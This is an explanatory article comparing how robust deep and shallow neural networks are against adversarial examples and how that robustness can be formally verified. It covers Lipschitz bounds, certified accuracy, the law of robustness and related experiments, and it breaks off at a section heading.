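# Robustness and formal verification of deep neural networks compared with shallow models

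## What robustness means and how it is assessed

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, with numerical settings that a computer adjusts until the function fits a set of examples. Deep neural networks, which stack many layers of these units, recognise images and speech, help with medical diagnosis and serve as components of autonomous cars. However, a change to a photograph too small for a person to notice can cause a deep network to misclassify it. Simpler, "shallow" models can fail in the same way. Robustness is a model's ability to give the same output despite such changes, and formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish that it will. It is an open question whether deep networks can be made robust as readily as shallow models, and to what extent their robustness can be proved.

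### Layers, units and depth

The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define a layer as the calculation f(Ax + b), which multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights A, adds a list of biases b, and applies a fixed function f to the result. Each number in the output comes from one unit, and the whole output is the input of the next layer. A common choice of f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

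One of Bollig's examples is a network with two inputs and three ReLU units, which receive x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂. The output adds the first two units and subtracts the third, so the result is always the larger of the two inputs. For inputs 3 and 2, the units produce 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 3. Bollig then keeps the structure but changes the weights, and the network outputs 3.049 for 3 and 2, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. This second network comes close to computing the maximum on these inputs, but it is hard to tell from its weights what it does on others. The same is true of a trained network, which can have millions of weights, and this is why its robustness takes work to assess.

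Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in a layer. *Lower Bounds on the Depth of Integral ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) includes the output layer when counting depth, while *The Cost of Simultaneous Controllability and Regularized Learning in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) counts only the hidden layers, those between input and output. Capacity is the range of functions a model can fit, and the number of parameters (weights and biases) is a rough measure of it. A network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and 10 outputs has 79,510 parameters. Extra depth and extra width both raise capacity, though not at the same rate. According to *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023), for some functions a single hidden layer needs exponentially more units than a deep network does. Differences between a deep model and a shallow one in an experiment may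 therefore reflect capacity as much as depth.

Nobody has settled where shallow ends. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* puts the line between one hidden layer and two. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning in Remote Sensing* (2017) allows shallow learners one or two layers and describes typical deep networks as having at least four or five. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) leaves the boundary open and fixes only a threshold for "very deep" learning, at a depth of more than ten. Four kinds of shallow model matter for the comparison with deep networks:

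- a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and has no hidden layer;
- a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example or examples;
- a decision-tree ensemble, in which many short sequences of yes-or-no tests vote;
- a network with one hidden layer.

These have little in common beyond the label, and a result about one need not hold for the next.

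### Adversarial examples and three kinds of accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Most work measures the change by its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any one pixel or feature, and limits it to a perturbation radius ε. Ordinary digital images store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets all the pixels change at once, each by up to eight steps. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the customary radii: 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and 1/255 for TinyImageNet (a harder set of photographs). MNIST allows a far larger radius because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank, and people can still read the digits after the change.

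A model is locally robust at an input x if its prediction stays the same for every input within radius ε of x. The prediction doesn't have to be correct. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "cat" is robust at every input and for any radius. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) therefore distinguishes robustness at a point from "robust loss", which counts an input as a failure if the model either mislabels it or is not robust there. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) include correctness in the robustness condition by requiring the true class to have the highest score at every point within the radius.

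Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a set of attacks, often a standard set called AutoAttack. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier, a program that proves or refutes properties of a network, has proved local robustness.

Suppose a model labels 850 of 1,000 test images correctly, attacks cause errors on 350 of those, and a verifier proves 400 of the remaining 500 safe. Clean accuracy is 85%, empirical robust accuracy is 50% and certified accuracy is 40%. The other 100 images have been neither successfully attacked nor proved safe, so the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 50%. Certified accuracy can never exceed empirical robust accuracy, because an input with a valid proof has no adversarial example. In practice,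 robust accuracy is much lower than clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust models on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, where clean accuracy ranges from 82% to 94% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 27% to 64%.

### The linear classifier, where the radius has a formula

For one kind of model the unsettled group is empty. A linear classifier with two classes computes a score w·x + b, the sum of each feature times its weight plus a bias, and chooses the class by the sign of the score. An attacker who may change each feature by at most ε, and who wants to drive a positive score down, does best to lower every feature that has a positive weight and raise every feature that has a negative one, each by the full ε. Every feature then takes ε times the size of its weight off the score. The prediction is on the point of flipping when the total loss equals the original score, which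 gives the exact radius:

ε* = |w·x + b| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the ℓ∞ distance from an input to the boundary between the classes. A change of that size reaches the boundary, and Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) prove in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* that no smaller change can alter the prediction. With more than two classes, the calculation runs once for each rival class, using the difference between its weights and those of the predicted class, and the smallest result is the radius.

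A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. If a classifier's weights all have size 0.1 and its score is 5, the radius is 5/78.4, or about 0.064, which is roughly 16 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. The formula ignores that pixels cannot go below 0 or above 1, so the true radius can be larger but not smaller. Doubling the weights and the bias also doubles the score, so the radius stays the same. The radius grows when the score is higher relative to the total size of the weights. If half the weights were zero and the score were still 5, the radius would double to about 0.128. Steunou and colleagues rely on this effect when they compress images in a way that sets many weights to zero.

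The formula makes a linear classifier easy to certify but does not make it robust. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained logistic regression, a linear classifier whose score converts to a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%. Because this is the strongest possible attack of that size against a linear model, certified accuracy at that radius is about 1%.

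Better training would not always make a linear model robust. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that when the averages of two classes are close together, any linear classifier that makes few errors must have low robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues note the underlying restriction that a linear model cannot keep its output constant around each training example and still give different examples different outputs. A network with even one hidden layer can do both if the layer is wide enough, but ordinary training does not encourage this.

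Deep networks have no comparable formula. A ReLU network is linear within any region of inputs where none of its units switches on or off, and the calculation above applies there. But the inputs within ε of an image usually fall in a great many such regions. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that computing the exact radius of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Researchers usually settle for a certified radius, which is provably no greater than the exact one.

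### Statistical, empirical and formal assessment

The 24029 series from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) divides methods of assessing robustness into three groups. Part 1, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), defines robustness broadly, as maintaining performance under any circumstances, including hardware failure. Local robustness within a radius is only a small part of this definition.

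Statistical methods measure performance on chosen data and compare it with a threshold. They can support a claim such as "the failure rate under these conditions is below 1%", with a stated level of confidence. ISO/IEC's draft Part 3, *Methodology for the use of statistical methods* (2025), describes these methods as not sound, meaning that they can pass a model that violates the property. However, they can range over the whole space of inputs and find counterexamples.

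ISO/IEC uses "empirical methods" to mean field trials, benchmarking and expert judgement. These show whether a system behaved acceptably in the situations tried, but another team may not be able to reproduce the result. The term can be confusing because researchers call accuracy measured under attack "empirical robust accuracy", while the draft of Part 3 lists adversarial testing among the statistical measures.

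Formal methods apply mathematical reasoning to every input in a defined set. According to ISO/IEC's *Methodology for the use of formal methods* (Part 2, 2023), they end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The same document notes the limitation that a proof of local robustness covers only inputs near one test image and does not extend to other images. Global properties, which hold for all possible inputs, are easier to state when each input has its own meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, than when the inputs are pixels.

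These methods can give very different results on a single input, as the linear classifier with 784 weights shows. Its robustness radius for the input is just under 0.064, so an adversarial example exists at ε = 0.07. Random testing that moves each pixel up or down by 0.07 with equal probability will not find it. The random moves mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.2, but the score would have to fall by 5. An attack that uses the signs of the weights to choose each pixel's direction lowers the score by about 5.5 and succeeds at the first attempt. At ε = 0.06 the same attack fails, and the formula proves that every other attack would fail too. Such a proof is hard to obtain for a deep network. Attacks on deep networks are heuristic searches, as Kaulen and colleagues note, and can miss adversarial examples that exist.

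The random test is still useful because it estimates how often ordinary noise would cause an error, which may be what matters for a sensor in a noisy environment. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) holds that testing and simulation give no formal guarantee but remain crucial for critical systems. It adds that probabilistic guarantees are hard to combine when engineers reason about a larger system that contains both AI and conventional software.

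The three parts of the series differ in status. Part 1, a Technical Report that ISO/IEC published in March 2021, gives background and imposes no requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it in December 2023. Part 2, which covers formal methods for neural networks, is a full International Standard and has been in force since August 2023. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which Part 1 calls the most common approach. Voting on its draft closed in April 2026, and ISO's catalogue still lists it as under development.

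### Three readings of the question, and four views

Whether deep networks can become robust "as readily" as shallow models depends on what the phrase means.

Two models can be compared by their robustness at equal accuracy. Accuracy must be held equal because a classifier that answers "cat" to every input is robust but inaccurate, and because making a network robust lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, *VanillaBench* finds that robust networks have clean accuracy 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points below that of ordinary networks with the same architecture. Kaulen and colleagues add that a training method can produce a range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, depending on its settings, so comparing two methods at one setting each can mislead. Comparing two kinds of model this way can mislead for the same reason.

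Comparing deep and shallow models on equal terms can mean giving them the same amount of data and computing. A deep network might match a shallow model's robustness only after training on many more examples, or only with adversarial training, which alters inputs at each step to cause errors and trains the network on them.

Models can also be compared by how easily their robustness can be proved. Here the linear classifier has an advantage that no deep ReLU network can match in general, because a single division gives its exact robustness radius. The logistic regression that failed on 99% of altered digits has this advantage too, so a model can be as easy as possible to verify and still do very badly on robustness at equal accuracy.

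Researchers disagree about what makes networks robust and how to assess robustness. Some argue that depth itself makes networks fragile, because each layer can enlarge a small change from the previous layer. Others argue that robustness needs large networks, because a function that is both accurate and flat around every example is complicated and takes many parameters to represent. Advocates of formal verification argue that only proof gives assurance, because a better attack might succeed where another failed. Advocates of testing and sampling reply that these methods are enough in practice and work on networks far too large for any verifier.

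## The case that depth makes networks fragile

According to the argument that depth makes networks fragile, a small change to the input can grow at each layer, and a deep network may have dozens of layers while a shallow model has only a few.

### The product of the layers' norms

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the greatest factor by which it can enlarge a change in its input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, derive an upper limit on this constant for a whole network. They measure changes by Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squares) rather than by the ℓ∞ norm. A ReLU layer computes max(0, Wx + b). Moving its input from x to x + r changes Wx + b by Wr, because the bias cancels, and the ReLU cannot make that difference larger. The layer's factor is therefore at most the norm of W, which is the most that the matrix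 can stretch any vector. When one layer follows another, their factors multiply, so a network of K layers has

Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖

Two layers of norm 1.5 can amplify a change in the input by a factor of up to 2.25, and twenty such layers by up to about 3,300. Layers of norm 1 can't amplify it, however many there are.

The limit gives a certified radius. Suppose the highest score exceeds the next by 10. A change of length r can reduce that gap by at most √2 times the Lipschitz constant times r. The two-layer network is provably safe against any change shorter than about 3.1, but the bound guarantees the twenty-layer network's safety only for changes shorter than about 0.002.

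Layer norms in real networks are often well above 1. Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper limits on the norms of the layers in AlexNet, an image classifier with eight weighted layers. The limits ranged from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth, and their product is about 790,000. *Parseval Networks* (2017) concludes that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth. In *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019), estimated bounds for networks with random weights grew exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. For a fixed total number of units, fewer and wider layers gave smaller bounds.

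The argument against depth is strongest if networks need layer norms above 1 to fit their data, and some evidence supports this. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) tracked a network with hidden layers of 256 units as it trained on a small set of digit-like signals. The product of the layer norms grew 66-fold, and the steepest slope measured at the training examples grew 63-fold. In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) derive a bound that accounts for training. This bound is also a product over layers, and each factor grows with the norm of the starting weights and the number of passes through the data. In their experiments, mostly on networks that take graphs as input, the choice of starting weights changed robustness by up to 50%.

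### Why the bound may be far from the truth

Szegedy and colleagues point out that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out. The bound is the product of the layers' norms, and it is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has norm 2, so the bound is 4, but together the layers leave positive inputs unchanged, and the true maximum stretch is 1.

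In ResNet50, a classifier with 50 layers, Khromov and Singh found that the product of norms was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope they measured on 200,000 photographs. The measured slope is only a lower limit, since the network may be steeper elsewhere. To check, they took the 1,000 photographs where a smaller network, ResNet18, was steepest and blended them, and the slopes rose by less than a factor of two. Blending photographs does not search for the worst case, but the true maximum would have to be far steeper than any slope they found to close the gap.

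For some networks, the product of the layers' norms provably far exceeds the true Lipschitz constant. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies untrained networks with a variant of He initialisation, a common way to set the random starting weights. If the biases are zero and the layers are wide enough, the true Lipschitz constant grows only with the square root of the logarithm of depth. Going from one hidden layer to 20 roughly doubles it. The square weight matrices in such a network have norms of about 2.8, and 20 of them multiply to about a billion. The view that depth makes networks fragile rests on worst-case sensitivity, which is what the proof measures, so the result contradicts it directly. However, the proof does not cover trained networks, and it requires a width that grows with the sixth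 power of depth, which is 64 million for 20 layers before multiplying by the number of inputs.

Even where the bound is accurate, it depends on the layers' norms as well as their number. Two layers of norm 58 allow slightly more amplification than 20 layers of norm 1.5. The Lipschitz constant also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by 1,000 divides the constant by 1,000 but changes no prediction. Similarly, doubling a linear classifier's weights and bias leaves its radius the same. Sensitivity therefore matters only relative to the highest score's lead over the next highest. A single layer doesn't guarantee safety either. Szegedy and colleagues fooled a lightly regularised linear classifier with changes of about the same average size as those that fooled networks with two hidden layers.

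### Average sensitivity and the starting weights

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, study average rather than worst-case sensitivity. They choose an input x at random from the data, and a random point x̂ within Euclidean distance ε of it. Multiplying the network's slope at x by the displacement gives an estimate of how far the scores move. Their measure, perturbation stability, is the average size of this movement over inputs, displacements and random starting weights W:

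P(f, ε) = E ‖∇f(x; W)ᵀ(x − x̂)‖

Despite the name, a larger value means a less robust network.

These results on depth apply to the lazy training regime, where a network fits its training data while its weights hardly move from their starting values. Very wide networks with the usual initialisations behave like this. The regime is easier to analyse because the starting weights, whose statistics are known, largely determine the trained network's slopes. In the non-lazy regime, the weights move a long way relative to their starting size, so the starting statistics predict those slopes poorly.

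The effect of depth then depends on the variance of the starting weights. In a network with m units per hidden layer, LeCun initialisation uses a variance of 1/m and He initialisation uses 2/m. A ReLU layer switches off about half of its units, which on average halves the squared length of the signal passing through it. He initialisation's doubled variance offsets this, so a small change to the input keeps its average length from layer to layer. Under LeCun initialisation, each layer multiplies the length by about 0.71, so eight more layers make the change 16 times smaller. Neural tangent kernel (NTK) initialisation, named after a theory of very wide networks, matches He between the hidden layers but scales the first and last layers differently.

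Zhu and colleagues prove the following upper bounds on P/ε, up to constant factors, for a network with L layers, d inputs and o outputs:

| Initialisation | Bound on P/ε | Effect of more layers |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | (√(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d)) × 0.71^(L−2) | Falls exponentially |
| He | √(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d) | Rises polynomially |
| NTK | √(L³m/o) · e^(−m/L³) + 1 | Rises polynomially |

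A variance larger than that of He initialisation would make the bound rise exponentially with depth. Zhu and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST with fully connected networks of 2 to 10 layers. As predicted, perturbation stability rose with depth under He initialisation and fell under LeCun initialisation.

Under He initialisation, the predicted harm from depth fades as networks become wider. For a network with ten layers, 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the term that contains depth is about 13 at a width of 1,000, while the other term is 0.11. At a width of 16,384, the depth term is about 0.00001. The theory's main assumption is lazy training, which is a property of wide networks, so the predicted harm is smallest in the networks where that assumption is most likely to hold.

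The benefit under LeCun initialisation is also smaller than it seems, because the scores shrink along with the changes to them. A less sensitive network is therefore not necessarily harder to fool. Zhu and colleagues add that the loss of signal makes deep networks with this initialisation hard to train.

They have no theorem about depth outside the lazy regime. Their non-lazy result covers only the early training of two-layer networks, where extra width improves average robustness. This gap is serious because their 110-layer network reached 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained from a non-lazy initialisation, close to the 92.9% of its lazy counterpart. Khromov and Singh found that measured sensitivity rose with depth in trained networks but not in the same networks before training, which suggests that theories based on the starting weights miss part of the effect.

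Perturbation stability also misses much of what matters against an attacker, because it tests random changes. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that if the boundary between classes is nearly flat, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter a prediction, where d is the number of inputs. With 784 inputs the factor is 28, which is also the ratio between the attack and the random test on the linear classifier with 784 weights. The factor is the same for all networks with the same number of inputs, so it need not distort a comparison between depths.

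Averaging over inputs loses more information. A network that is almost flat around 99 images and very steep around the hundredth can have the same perturbation stability as one that is slightly steep around all 100. The measure also uses only the slope at each input, so it misses any steeper region within the radius.

### Limiting sensitivity layer by layer

If amplification through the layers is the problem, limiting each layer should help. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) cap the norms of the weight matrices after every training step. They compared two fully connected networks that both classify about 45% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, one with a product bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. On 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound kept its accuracy under larger attacks. Matching clean accuracy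 strengthens the comparison, but the two networks also had different training algorithms, so the norms may not explain the whole difference.

The same researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with 145 million parameters. With norms capped at 1, the bound for the whole model was 10, but it predicted only 21.2% of the next tokens (words or parts of words) in internet text, against 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model's accuracy took a cap of 16, and the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. This is the best evidence that small norms reduce accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that large norms make deep networks fragile. The largest internal value in the matching model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained one, so the matching model was evidently operating far from its worst case.

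Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed (2025), in *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks*, leave the norms alone and skip layers instead. Stochastic depth is an older training method that bypasses randomly chosen layers at each step. A bypassed layer passes its input on unchanged, so its factor is 1. Nayal and colleagues make skipping more likely towards the end of the network, where they expect sensitivity to build up. For layer l of L, the probability is

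p(l) = 1 − κ^(l/L)

with κ set to 0.7. They tested the method on ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer with 12 blocks, using CIFAR-10 and a radius of 8/255. PGD-20 is an attack that takes 20 small steps in whichever direction most increases the error.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Mean measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skipping | 91.0% | 30.4% | 0.0111 |
| Skipping rises linearly to 10% | 89.3% | 26.0% | 0.0153 |
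| Lipschitz-guided skipping | 90.9% | 33.1% | 0.0119 |

With skipping, accuracy under attack rose by 2.7 percentage points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Nayal and colleagues also estimated sensitivity by changing each input by a length of 1/255 and dividing the resulting change in the output by that length. Both the mean and the maximum were slightly higher than without skipping, so these measurements do not show that a lower Lipschitz constant improved the accuracy.

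The derivation is also inconclusive. A layer with factor ℓ and probability p of being skipped has an expected factor of (1 − p)ℓ + p. Nayal and colleagues simplify this to 1 − p + pℓ, which swaps the probabilities of skipping and keeping the layer. In their version, more skipping raises the bound whenever ℓ is above 1. The correct expression does support the idea. For 12 layers of factor 1.5, their schedule would cut the expected product from about 130 to about 64. But this is an average over the partial networks that occur during training. Also, standard self-attention, which is central to transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

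It is also unclear which schedule Nayal and colleagues tested. Their formula gives the last layer a 30% chance of being skipped, while their worked example gives about 10%. If the example is right, the schedule was very similar to the linear one, which did 7 points worse under PGD-20. They acknowledge that they have not verified a bound for the whole network.

### What the view predicts

If depth itself makes networks fragile, adding layers should lower accuracy under attack when clean accuracy, number of parameters and training method stay the same. But a deeper network with the same number of parameters must have narrower layers, so a fair test also has to separate the effect of depth from that of width.

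If depth makes networks fragile, sensitivity measured near real inputs should increase with depth relative to the gap between the top two class scores. An increase in the product of the layers' norms would not be enough evidence, because each added layer with a norm above 1 increases the product whether or not the network becomes easier to fool.

If the amplification argument is right, the harm should also shrink as the norms approach 1. If deep and shallow networks with the same product of norms and the same clean accuracy proved equally robust, the norms would be responsible rather than the number of layers. The theory of Zhu and colleagues predicts more narrowly that depth should increase average sensitivity under He initialisation, though less so in wider networks, and reduce it under LeCun initialisation. The strongest evidence against the view would be deeper networks, with norms well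 above 1, that withstand strong attacks at least as well as shallower networks of equal clean accuracy.

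## The case that robustness needs large networks

The opposing view is that networks are fragile because they are too simple for the task, and that depth contributes little to the problem. On this view, a classifier needs more parameters to keep its output nearly constant around every example than to label the examples correctly.

### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start from the worst-case attack on a linear model. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack changes each input by ε and shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with n even though the ℓ∞ norm of the change stays at ε. With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score moves by about 0.8 for an image with 784 pixels and by about 150 for a colour photograph with 150,528 values. This alone does not make larger images easier to attack, because the original score may also grow with the number of inputs.

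Goodfellow and colleagues extend the argument to deep networks because designers make these nearly linear on purpose. A ReLU unit, for example, passes positive signals on unchanged, which makes training easier. They tested the idea with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that treats the network as linear around an input and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the error. If networks curved sharply near their inputs, this single step would often fail. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.25, it usually succeeded:

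| Model | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Deep network, ordinary training | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow radial basis function network | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Deep network, adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The linear classifier, whose output cannot stay constant around each example and still separate the examples, did worst. A radial basis function network is strongly non-linear because it responds only to inputs close to a stored point. It made fewer errors than the ordinary deep network despite being shallow, so depth does not explain this result. However, it generalises poorly, so the two networks were not equally accurate. The adversarially trained network had 1,600 units per layer, up from 240 in the original design.

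Later measurements challenge the assumption that deep networks are linear near their inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) follows the straight line from an image to its FGSM version and finds that it crosses many linear regions, more than a line in a random direction does. This weakens linearity as an explanation for adversarial examples in deep networks, although a function can pass through many regions with similar slopes and still increase steadily. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, object that some attacks succeed by changing one pixel, so adversarial examples don't require many tiny changes. But a one-pixel attack usually needs a large change to that pixel, which a small ℓ∞ radius rules out. These attacks show that adversarial examples can have another cause, though they don't refute the argument about linear models.

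### Networks too small to learn robustness

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, directly tested how capacity affects robustness. Their smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights (filters) across the image, and one fully connected hidden layer. It had 2 filters in the first layer, 4 in the second and 64 hidden units. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers and trained each network on ordinary images, on FGSM examples and on examples from PGD, the multi-step attack, using a radius of 0.3 for both attacks.

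When trained against PGD, the smallest networks gave the same answer for every image. The same networks could learn to classify ordinary images accurately, so they had enough capacity for the task but not for doing it robustly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read the approximate results off the published chart. Robust accuracy jumped from 10%, the accuracy of always guessing the same one of ten digits, to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at around 3 million.

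Robustness proved harder to achieve on photographs. In 2017, an adversarially trained network with layers ten times the usual width correctly classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with a radius of 8/255. The best model in the 2026 VanillaBench comparison reaches 64% under AutoAttack at the same radius.

Size does not help much without the right training. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that networks of every size in these experiments had zero accuracy against PGD after ordinary training. Training on FGSM examples at large radii did not protect them against PGD either, so the 17.9% error rate that Goodfellow and colleagues measured under FGSM probably makes their network look more robust than it was.

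By contrast, *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) concludes that capacity brings no real robustness. It reports that wider networks resisted FGSM and PGD better but were more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises a different measure of error. Mądry and colleagues saw no such weakness when they ran PGD with the Carlini–Wagner measure on their wide CIFAR-10 network, which scored 46.8% accuracy. However, the original Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, while PGD stays within a fixed radius, so the two findings are not directly comparable.

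In all the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the larger networks had wider layers but the same number of layers. The results support the claim that robustness requires capacity, but the researchers did not test the effect of depth.

### The law of robustness

Fitting n training examples exactly generally takes about n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke prove that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of inputs. They make four assumptions:

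- The model has p adjustable parameters of limited size, and its output varies smoothly with them. Without a size limit, a single parameter could index an enormous list of functions.
- The labels contain some noise, meaning that the input does not fully determine them.
- The model fits the training labels more closely than the noise level, so it has partly memorised the noise.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry: on nearly all of them, any function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average. This holds for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, for example, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

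Then, with high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p)

The proof is a counting argument. It starts with one function with Lipschitz constant L and random labels, each −1 or 1. Because of isoperimetry, the function cannot be near −1 on a large share of inputs and near 1 on another large share, so one of the two values has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²). The chance that the function matches all n labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so the chance that any of them matches all the labels is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula.

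MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. The formula gives these minimum values:

| Parameters | Minimum Lipschitz constant, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 200,000 | 15 |
| 3 million | 4 |
| 47 million | 1 |

The law assumes inputs are scaled so that typical examples are about 1 apart. If the constant is near 1, the output can change from one label to the other only over roughly that distance. If the constant is 28, the output can change within about a twenty-eighth of that distance.

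Taken literally, the table suggests that a smooth MNIST classifier needs 47 million parameters, but Mądry and colleagues reached 95% robust accuracy with 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that the number of pixels overstates d, because images of digits vary in far fewer independent ways. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 would reduce nd to between 1 and 10 million. They call the comparison highly speculative. The law concerns training error and Euclidean distance, while the experiments measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks. The tenfold range for the dimension also makes it easy to find agreement between the law and the experiments. By similar reasoning, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that robust models for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of 2021 had at most about a billion.

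### What the law leaves open

The law is stated in terms of parameters, not layers. For a network with D layers, Bubeck and Sellke derive a minimum of about √(nd/(Dp)), which appears to favour depth. However, D has almost no effect if the product of the layers' norms, on which the case against depth is based, stays within reasonable limits. Bubeck and Sellke know of no very deep network that achieves the lower minimum.

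They also show that a shallow model can meet the limit. It places a smooth bump of the right height at each training example and adds the bumps together. For MNIST this takes 60,000 × 785, or about 47 million, parameters, which is just enough to store every image and its label. But having enough parameters does not guarantee a useful classifier. This model is smooth and fits its training data perfectly, but in high dimensions nearly every new input lies outside all the bumps, where the output is zero.

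The law also does not apply to a model whose training stops before it fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which early stopping improved robustness, as this would suggest. Compressing a large network into a small one does not avoid the law, because the small network still has too few parameters.

The Lipschitz constant depends on the scale of the scores, so in *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead use the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. They prove that, under isoperimetry, this distance is at most about √(p/(nd)) for a classifier that fits noisy labels, so a large average distance again takes about nd parameters. This result concerns robustness more directly and covers networks whose output jumps from one value to another. Because the distance is an average,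 some inputs may lie much closer to the boundary.

The factor d depends on isoperimetry. Without that assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) obtains a minimum of only about √(n/p), which for MNIST falls to 1 at 60,000 parameters instead of 47 million. Nobody has established how closely real images satisfy isoperimetry, so it is unclear whether robustness requires a very large network or an ordinary one.

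The original law also does not cover robust generalisation, meaning whether robustness on the training examples carries over to new ones. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, make a first connection between the two. No model's average error on new data can fall below the noise level. If a smooth model fits its training data more closely than that, its error under attack must be higher on new data than on the training data. From this gap they derive a minimum Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d) for any distribution of inputs. For MNIST, n^(1/d) is about 1.01, so this minimum hardly constrains the model. Even an effective dimension of 15 raises n^(1/d) only to about 2.1. For models with a small error under attack, they derive a different minimum that also depends on the perturbation radius.

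The number of parameters does not appear directly in either result. More and colleagues note that it appears only under a further assumption, such as isoperimetry. Their work connects smoothness to robustness on new data but does not prove that larger networks generalise more robustly.

### Robust learning can need more data

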